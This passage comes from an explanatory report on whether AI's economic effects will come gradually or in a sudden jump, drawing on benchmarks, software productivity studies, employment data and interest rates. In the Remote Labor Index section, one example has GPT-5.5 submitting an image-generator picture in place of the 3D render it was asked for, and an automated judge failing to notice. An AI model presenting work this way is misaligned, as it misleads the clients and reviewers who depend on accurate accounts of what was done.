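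The table shows what each slope implies for a model that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks.

| Length of task | Success with slope −0.27 | Success with slope −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 57% | 75% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 43% | 25% |
| 100 hours | 37% | 10% |

On the steeper slope, tasks of a given length go from failure to success more quickly as models improve, though "crashing" is a strong word for it. If the length of task that AI can handle doubled every four months, the success rate on tasks of any given length would take about four and a half years to rise from 10% to 90%. At the pace Mertens and colleagues measured, that would take about 12 years. Their formula may understate the speed in software, because a curve fitted to many models can be flatter than the curve for any one of them.

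Mertens and colleagues also report that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. In their data, success falls so slowly as tasks get longer that a rise of two percentage points in success is enough to double the length, compared with about eight points in METR's. Their shorter doubling time therefore doesn't show faster progress than METR's figures, and they prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself.

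### Why software looks different

Several explanations for the gap between the slopes fail. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks, some of which take only seconds, changes its slope only to −0.99. Errors in workers' estimates of how long tasks take would account for the gap only if a typical estimate were wrong by a factor of 5.5. When Mertens and colleagues fit each of the 41 models separately, most still have fairly flat curves.

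They think the most important difference is in the tasks themselves. METR used well-defined problems, such as finding a subtle bug, while many of the job tasks had no single right answer. Occupation alone doesn't explain the different results, since even computing and mathematical jobs had a slope of only −0.29 in their data.

The form of the test may matter more. METR gives a model a computer and a problem that takes many steps, each depending on the last. Mertens and colleagues asked for a written answer of no more than 700 words. A worker might say that a market report takes a week because gathering the figures takes four days, but the prompt already contained them. The model then had a much shorter job than the worker estimated, so a long task would look almost as easy as a short one.

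### METR's measurements by late 2026

METR summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the horizon had doubled every seven months, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. If the horizon doubled every four months from then, it would reach about 31 hours by November 2026.

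Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete now doubles every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, these models are less than two months ahead of the earlier trend. So AI has improved extremely fast, but without a jump, on software tasks whose results can be checked.

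The exact time horizons are much less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different ways of estimating how long people take to do the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those estimates could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. If a model improved at a constant pace, its time horizon would therefore rise quickly from three minutes to 30, then take much longer to reach five hours. Someone tracking only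 the horizon might mistake the fast early rise for a breakthrough.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests, some of which required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The steady trend in software is therefore a poor guide to work whose quality a computer can't check.

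### What a rising average can hide

A flat slope shows that tasks of one length do not all become possible together, but it can't rule out sudden gains on tasks that have something else in common. Suppose a new ability lets AI do a tenth of all tasks, which it had always failed before, and these are spread evenly across lengths. Average success would rise by ten points at every length, as it would if AI had become slightly more reliable at everything.

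METR's data suggest that AI goes from reliably failing to reliably succeeding at many tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A rising average may therefore consist of many small jumps at different dates.

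Still, Mertens and colleagues' results are good evidence that no single ability made AI newly capable of a large share of written work between mid-2024 and late 2025. Success rose over several rounds of new models, and the separate quarterly estimates lie close to a steady trend.

We can learn much less from their evidence about abilities that were missing throughout. Every prompt had to contain all the information the task required, and GPT-5 screened out examples that a model could not complete with text alone. In a test like this, the building firm's AI bookkeeper might receive an invoice, a bank statement and a note about the supplier's instalment plan, then write a letter explaining the mismatch. It would not have to remember the plan from March, find the bank statement or phone the supplier. A person has in effect supplied the memory and software skills that Barnett and Patel thought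 AI lacked, so the study can't show what would happen if AI gained them.

Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, AI will complete most of these tasks acceptably 88 to 97% of the time by 2030. They treat this as a fast scenario because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power at the past rate. But the newest model they tested came out in August 2025, so the estimate doesn't reflect any faster progress in 2026.

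### From ten tasks to one workflow

Even if AI improves steadily at individual tasks, its ability to complete whole workflows could surge late, for the reason Kremer gave in the O-ring model. The table applies the 2025 success rate and the two ends of the 2030 projection to a ten-task workflow.

| Success on each task | All ten succeed if failures are independent | All ten succeed if failures always coincide | Average number of tasks a person must redo |
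|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 70% | 3 |
| 88% | 28% | 88% | 1.2 |
| 97% | 74% | 97% | 0.3 |

At the measured pace, success on a typical task would rise from 70% in 2025 to about 93% in 2030. If tasks fail independently, success on the whole workflow would rise from 3% to about 50% over the same period. That rise would be gradual, with gains of no more than about 12 percentage points in any year.

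Adding more tasks to a workflow would delay the rise in its success rate without making it much steeper. Once each task is fairly reliable, the average number of failures per run falls by about 30% a year, whether the workflow has ten tasks or a hundred. The success rate can therefore rise by at most about 13 percentage points in any one year. With METR's steeper slope and a four-month doubling time, the limit would be about 35 points, so unattended software work could change much more abruptly than written office work.

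Human correction again makes much of the benefit arrive earlier. At 70% reliability, a person who can spot the failures redoes only three of the ten tasks, but they must check all ten, so the saving is smaller than the figure in the last column.

The change is also less abrupt when failures tend to coincide. If some firms' records are so messy that AI fails at every task, while other firms keep records that AI can always handle, the firms with usable records can automate the whole workflow early. The rest will have to wait for better AI or clean up their records.

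Failures are harder to deal with when they repeat on the same task. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would all fail less than 2% of the time. But GPT-5 failed every attempt on about a third of METR's roughly two-hour tasks, so retrying would have helped far less than its average success rate suggests.

### The same easy question sixteen times

Researchers at Google measured this kind of consistency directly in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 136 simple problems, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each problem had four versions, for a total of 544 questions, and they tested 18 models several times on each question.

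The five most consistent models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. But they averaged 86% on a stricter measure, the chance of giving 16 correct answers when tried four times on each of four versions of a question.

Gemini 4 Carbon's errors cluster by question. It was right 95.6% of the time on single tries. If every answer had been independent, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row only about 49% of the time, but it did so 80.5% of the time. It usually got a particular question either right on every try or wrong on every try. However, failing one version of a problem was a poor predictor of whether it would fail the others. A firm that tests an AI system on one invoice layout therefore can't safely assume that it will read a slightly different one.

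Small gains on single tries can bring large gains in consistency. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86% on single tries and 50% on a strict measure of consistency, while its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 93% and 74%.

Different companies' models often fail on the same question. On one problem about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Using a second company's model to check the first would often have missed the mistake.

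About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its consistency rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following problems, but only from 67% to 70% on vision problems. Vision could therefore remain a weakness after reasoning has become very reliable.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these results don't mean that AI fails one everyday question in 25. People answered 91% of the original versions correctly, which is below the best models' score on single tries. Nobody tested whether people would be right 16 times in a row.

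### Whole freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether AI can finish a complete piece of paid work. It uses 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. Reviewers compare AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

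When the index began, the best AI system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the highest score on the July 2026 leaderboard. The best system's odds of success rose about sevenfold in under a year, while the odds on written tasks rose by only about half over the 15 months that Mertens and colleagues studied.

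Some of that rise came from better testing conditions. The earlier systems could spend up to $30 on each project, while Fable 5 could spend up to $150 and had a second AI agent to criticise its work. If every project had used the full $150, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. Many projects cost less than the limit.

AI had 70% success on written tasks and 2.5% on whole projects at about the same time. The number of tasks in a project doesn't seem to explain this gap. Ten independent tasks at 70% each would all succeed 3% of the time, which is close to the project rate, but longer projects should then have failed more often. The Center for AI Safety found that success stayed level or rose slightly as projects took freelancers longer.

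A missing or weak ability fits that pattern better. Scale Labs found that 46% of the earlier systems' failures involved poor quality, such as childlike drawings, and 36% involved incomplete work. One picture that an AI system can't draw well may ruin a two-hour project as surely as a two-week one. If so, improving that one ability could make many projects succeed at once, which is closer to Barnett's argument than to a rising tide.

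AI that can't use design software well may also be a poor judge of work that other AI has done with it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on earlier models. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made an attractive picture of a bathroom with an image generator instead of rendering its crude 3D model, and catching this required opening the 3D file.

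Even a perfect score on the index would not mean full automation. The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients. Brand and Burnham (2026) also point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that its projects are well defined and largely self-contained. In ordinary work, someone first has to find out what the client wants.

### Why the unevenness may last

Researchers often use "jaggedness" to describe how AI does very well on some hard tasks but fails at some easy ones. Some expect it to disappear once AI can work as a drop-in remote employee or automate its own research. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner gives several reasons it may persist even as AI keeps improving.

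One reason is that developers can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. They have no comparable way to score a business strategy whose results will take years to appear. METR's results on judgment are consistent with this explanation, but two tasks are too few to establish it.

AI also needs information that may be hard to give it. A programmer can give AI an entire codebase as text. Toner contrasts this with the job of a colleague who manages a research centre's finances at Georgetown University. The colleague has to use several awkward websites, recognise which official instructions are out of date, and know whom to ask for an exception. Mertens and colleagues put the necessary information in each prompt, but in a job like the finance manager's, finding that information is much of the work.

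AI also has to work in settings where people may try to deceive it. A customer may try to trick an AI agent into paying a false refund, whereas a scientist who uses AI in the laboratory wants it to succeed. Other jobs mix desk work with physical experience, as when an event planner walks through a venue before booking it. Toner thinks AI may eventually overcome all these obstacles and could be very disruptive before it does.

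These obstacles may not disappear at the same time. AI that learns how a workplace operates, as a new employee does, could become useful in thousands of offices soon after its release, but the firms most exposed to fraud might still not let it handle their customers' money.

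## What economic data would reveal a jump, and what do they show now?

Steady gains in AI's abilities could come before a jump in its economic effect or before decades of gradual change. Telling which is coming requires data on firms, payrolls and markets that would differ between the two cases. Some of these data could warn of a jump by showing that a few steps still done by people are holding back large gains. Others, such as national productivity, can only confirm a jump that has already begun.

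### Does finished output lag behind the automated step?

If a few human steps hold back a workflow, AI can greatly speed up the steps it performs while finished output barely changes. Automating the remaining steps could then increase output substantially. Without such bottlenecks, finished output should rise nearly as fast as the automated work. Software is the best place to look for this pattern, because AI does much of the coding and programmers' tools record each stage.

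Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been about equally active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

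| Stage of the work | Activity compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

The gain from AI shrinks at every stage. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human effort that follows it is 0.25, so the two are strong complements. If they were equally important, doubling AI's part alone would raise output by 21%, and even an unlimited amount of it would raise output by only 26%. Doubling both parts would double output. This is some of the most direct evidence that a weak link is limiting AI's effect.

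But better AI may not be able to remove the weak link. Demirer and colleagues also tracked four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. In most of them, the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. A growing share of new apps never attracts even a modest audience. Either the extra apps are poor or people need time to discover them. If users' attention is the limit, AI that could review and release software by itself would mainly produce more unused apps.

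The developers chose when to adopt AI, so they may have been starting busy projects anyway. Matching each adopter with someone from a year earlier keeps private AI users out of the comparison group, but anything else that changed during the year could affect the result. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the value.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output within a year with AI's help. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The pull requests also got larger, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces.

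AI's share of that increase is uncertain. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. By their preferred estimate, output rose about 12% when a developer adopted AI and reached 46% above its earlier level as the developer used AI more. The rest of the doubling occurred among all developers at the same time, perhaps because of better models, automated reviewers or something unrelated to AI. The company also put no limit on spending on AI tools, so the researchers regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. They did not measure whether customers received more useful software.

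Much larger gains in AI's part of the work than in the finished product can be a sign of a coming jump, but we can't use this gap to predict when it would happen. The gap could also close gradually. Demirer and colleagues find that autocomplete helped only with writing code, while newer agents also help with later stages.

### Do gains grow faster than AI's share of the work?

If tasks must be done in fixed proportions and workers can move freely between them, the formula predicts that gains will grow faster than the share of tasks AI does. The table compares this prediction with a case where every automated task adds the same amount.

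| Share of tasks automated | Gain if tasks are complements | Gain if each task adds the same |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% | 22% |
| 40% | 67% | 44% |
| 80% | 400% | 89% |

When AI does a fifth of the work, the two predictions differ by three percentage points, which is too little for most studies to detect. When it does four-fifths, the difference is unmistakable. The comparison is therefore useful only once some firms have automated most of a workflow.

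In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives and found that AI use was widespread but shallow. The Harvard economist Jason Furman divides firms into three groups, according to 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He says that most have not yet used AI on a large scale, some have become less productive because they are paying people to work out how to use it, and perhaps 10% have worked it out and gained a lot.

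Data from the firm that set out to double its output hint at rising returns to AI use. The quarter of developers who used AI most produced about three times as much as before, average users produced 5 to 26% more, and light users gained nothing. But the heavy users may have used AI more because they had more to do. Their output also varied widely before they adopted AI, and the number of lines AI writes doesn't show how much of a job it does.

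GitHub data on successive AI coding tools are evidence against a jump. Autocomplete raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, while all three generations of tools together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. The gain in commits became five times as large, but the gain in releases only tripled. Complementarity predicts this pattern while people still do the later steps, so the data don't rule out a large gain when AI takes over those steps.

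If developers had been waiting for one missing ability, their output should jump when a new model supplies it. A study by He and colleagues found no clear extra gain for AI users after any of three releases of Anthropic's Claude models between September 2025 and February 2026. By the last release, however, only 36 developers still worked without AI, too few for a precise comparison. By contrast, Demirer and colleagues found that gains followed the timing of major model launches.

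### Is human review disappearing or moving?

If many firms are close to the point at which the translation firm stopped paying reviewers, some should already be using AI's work without anyone reading it, with no increase in costly mistakes. If change is gradual, people will keep checking the work, but later, less often or only when it is risky.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. But the total number of changes roughly tripled, so people reviewed more changes overall even though they reviewed a smaller share.

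| For every 100 changes before | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, while the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Each change got less human attention on average, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

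The quality data suggest more strongly that a threshold is approaching. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Late in the study, the company began letting AI review and approve some changes automatically. But bugs can take months to surface, and the study had no data on security flaws, outages or how hard the code will be to maintain. The company may also have relaxed its reviews because its reviewers couldn't keep up, not because AI had become reliable.

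The evidence from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the code changes that showed no trace of AI, and that rate hardly changed after coding agents arrived. The typical rate for AI-assisted changes was about eight percentage points lower. That gap vanished when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it seems to come from a few people who submit many changes.

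*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports much less scrutiny. Most changes that people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Changes from people with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The two papers cover different projects, and volunteers who maintain a small project may not have reviewed much even before AI.

If a few leading firms review less of their AI output, that could be an early sign of job losses elsewhere, because their competitors can use the same models. The most useful figure would be the cost of mistakes in unreviewed work relative to the cost of reviewing it, but few firms publish either cost.

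### Do pay and hiring rise and then fall?

If Gans and Goldfarb are right, pay or hiring for the tasks machines can't yet do should rise before a jump, then fall sharply once machines can do them. Gradual replacement would bring a slow decline from the start.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence, using the payroll company ADP's records of 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by 10% in the other three-fifths. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others.

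Firms produced this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Base pay hardly changed, though the records leave out bonuses and shares. Meanwhile, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Among workers over 40, employment grew faster where people used AI mainly to assist their work. This is consistent with AI making experienced workers more valuable, but their pay has not risen to match.

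The gap has widened steadily. It was 15% in July 2025, after 32 months, and 19% in June 2026, after 43. It grew by an average of about 0.47 percentage points a month over the first 32 months and 0.36 over the next 11, so the widening has not accelerated even though AI improved greatly. Fortune similarly reported growth of about half a point a month, "consistently, month after month".

Across occupations, however, the pattern looks more like a threshold. The table shows youth employment growth relative to the least exposed fifth of occupations, in percentage points.

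| AI exposure of the occupation | Difference | Difference after accounting for education |
|---|---|---|
| Second fifth | +3.9 | +6.5 |
| Middle fifth | −1.3 | +4.9 |
| Fourth fifth | −14.5 | −6.5 |
| Most exposed fifth | −17.9 | −9.1 |

Employment changes little except in occupations highly exposed to AI, where it drops. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees halves the drop and leaves the estimates imprecise. Exposed jobs may be shrinking because recent graduates are less well prepared, for instance after the pandemic disrupted their education, rather than because of AI. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of its real effect.

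Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Young people's employment in exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, so part of the later fall reversed that boom, although employment has since dropped well below its level before the boom. The gap is also much smaller in national survey data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the payroll records but only two points in a large government survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

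Other evidence is mixed. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, cites research that found less hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and the United Kingdom. But *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, which uses official American industry data, associates AI with a shift towards younger and less educated workers.

Hiring data can give some advance warning, because a firm that expects to automate a job can stop filling vacancies before it dismisses anyone. High employment in an occupation gives little reassurance, because it can still fall later, as it did for telephone operators after 1970.

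### Does national productivity bend upwards?

A jump would make output per hour rise several times faster than usual, while gradual change might add half a percentage point to one point to its annual growth for decades. If annual growth typically differs from its average by about one point, a five-point increase in growth would stand out within a year, but it would take about 16 years to be confident of a half-point increase. National productivity data can therefore confirm a jump soon after it begins, but they can't show beforehand that one is coming.

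The latest U.S. productivity figures are strong. Output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' December release, *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But the actual increase over the quarter was about 1.2%, and output per hour was up 2.4% from a year earlier.

Quarterly estimates change a lot. BLS first put the third-quarter rate at 3.6% and the rise over the year at 2.1% (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Earlier in 2026, it put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2%. It must have lowered that figure since, because 4.9% is the fastest rate since 2020.

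Over the longer record, productivity growth has improved moderately. It has averaged 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. Output per hour is therefore about 5% higher than it would have been at the 1.5% rate. By AI Impacts' measure, that gain equals about three and a half years of growth at the earlier rate, but it was spread over nearly seven years, and much of it came before businesses could have used generative AI widely.

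Economists disagree about how much of the improvement is due to AI. Brynjolfsson's "harvest phase" is the optimistic view. In the Yicai interview, Furman guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, roughly a tenth of the improvement. He expects productivity to grow about 2.5% a year, not the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also find that AI's effect has been small so far, and they attribute the recent pickup mainly to older causes. They completed most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

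In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Philip Luck, an economist at the think tank CSIS, offers a rival explanation. He argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since let their workforces shrink. Output kept growing at about its earlier pace while hours grew more slowly, so output per hour rose without any new technology. In the internet boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3% a year to 5%.

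Labour-saving AI would also produce slower growth in hours with steady output, so Luck compared industries. Hours growth slowed most in those that had kept the most surplus workers. None of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries would slow hours growth most or become more productive. This is good evidence against a large effect up to 2024, when the detailed industry data end, but it doesn't cover the effects of the much more capable agents of 2026. Luck also cites an estimate that productivity grew only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, after removing the effect of working people and machines harder.

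By contrast, a baseline analysis of the official industry accounts by the Bureau of Economic Analysis found that AI raised productivity, but the result became less robust when the researchers changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link across the whole economy but gains of about 30% in two particular uses. Large gains in a few uses and almost none overall are consistent with a weak-link economy, but also with any new technology that few firms use heavily.

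Firms' own reports are more positive. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. But executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues perceived larger gains than their firms' figures showed. Executives may notice improvements that the figures miss, such as better service, or they may be telling investors what they want to hear.

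Building AI can also raise output before anyone uses it productively. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small because firms import most of the equipment. Spending prompted by higher share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. A jump of the kind Barnett describes would have to appear in the productivity of industries that use AI, not only in demand for chips and buildings.

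### Do markets expect faster growth?

Interest rates could move years before output does. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save today, and firms that expect high returns want to borrow more. Both push up the *real* interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. A standard formula puts it at

r = ρ + γ × g

where g is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ measures people's impatience, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 10% implies 11%.

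If lenders were certain that growth would rise from 2% to 10% in five years, the real rate on a ten-year loan would be roughly the average of five years at 3% and five at 11%, or 7%. If they gave the jump only a one in ten chance, the rate would be about 3.4%, and government borrowing could easily have as large an effect as that 0.4-point rise. Long-term real rates could therefore reveal that lenders confidently expect a jump, but not that they give it a small chance.

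The formula also assumes that savers expect to share in the growth. People who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more, which would push interest rates down. Their worry is plausible, since workers' share of output in the BLS figures fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

Short-term rates are rising. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, reported on December 8 that the Federal Reserve was likely to raise its main rate the next day to between 4% and 4.25%. This is weak evidence about expected growth in the 2030s, because the Federal Reserve sets the rate mainly in response to inflation and employment, and Furman notes that inflation was already above its target. He also argues that AI-related spending pushes rates up by adding to demand. Rates can therefore rise because companies are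 building data centres, even if the data centres never raise productivity.

Share prices have responded much more strongly, but they reflect the expected profits of particular companies. Those profits, like AI companies' revenue, can grow faster or slower than total output. Faster growth also tends to raise interest rates, which lowers the present value of distant profits.

Share prices can reverse quickly too. On July 23, 2026, according to 冯, America's seven largest technology companies lost about $800 billion in market value as investors worried about the cost of AI. The outlook for AI's abilities can hardly have changed that much in a day. A large, lasting rise in long-term real interest rates, together with higher expected profits at firms that use AI rather than build it, would be a more convincing sign of a jump than a boom in technology shares.

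The table sets out the readings as of early December 2026.

| Signal of a jump | Latest reading | Can it warn in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Finished output lags behind AI's part of the work | Large lag in software, perhaps partly from weak demand | Yes, but without a date |
| Gains grow faster than AI's share of the work | Unclear, because few firms have automated enough | Yes, once some firms approach full automation |
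| Firms stop reviewing AI's work | Smaller share reviewed at one firm, but more reviews in total | Yes, if leading firms move first |
| Pay and hiring rise, then fall | Less hiring of young workers, little change in pay | Hiring may; pay and total employment mostly confirm |
| National productivity growth rises sharply | Moderately faster, with AI's share small or disputed | No, it only confirms |
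| Markets expect much faster growth | Technology shares and short-term rates up, for several possible reasons | In principle, but false alarms are likely |
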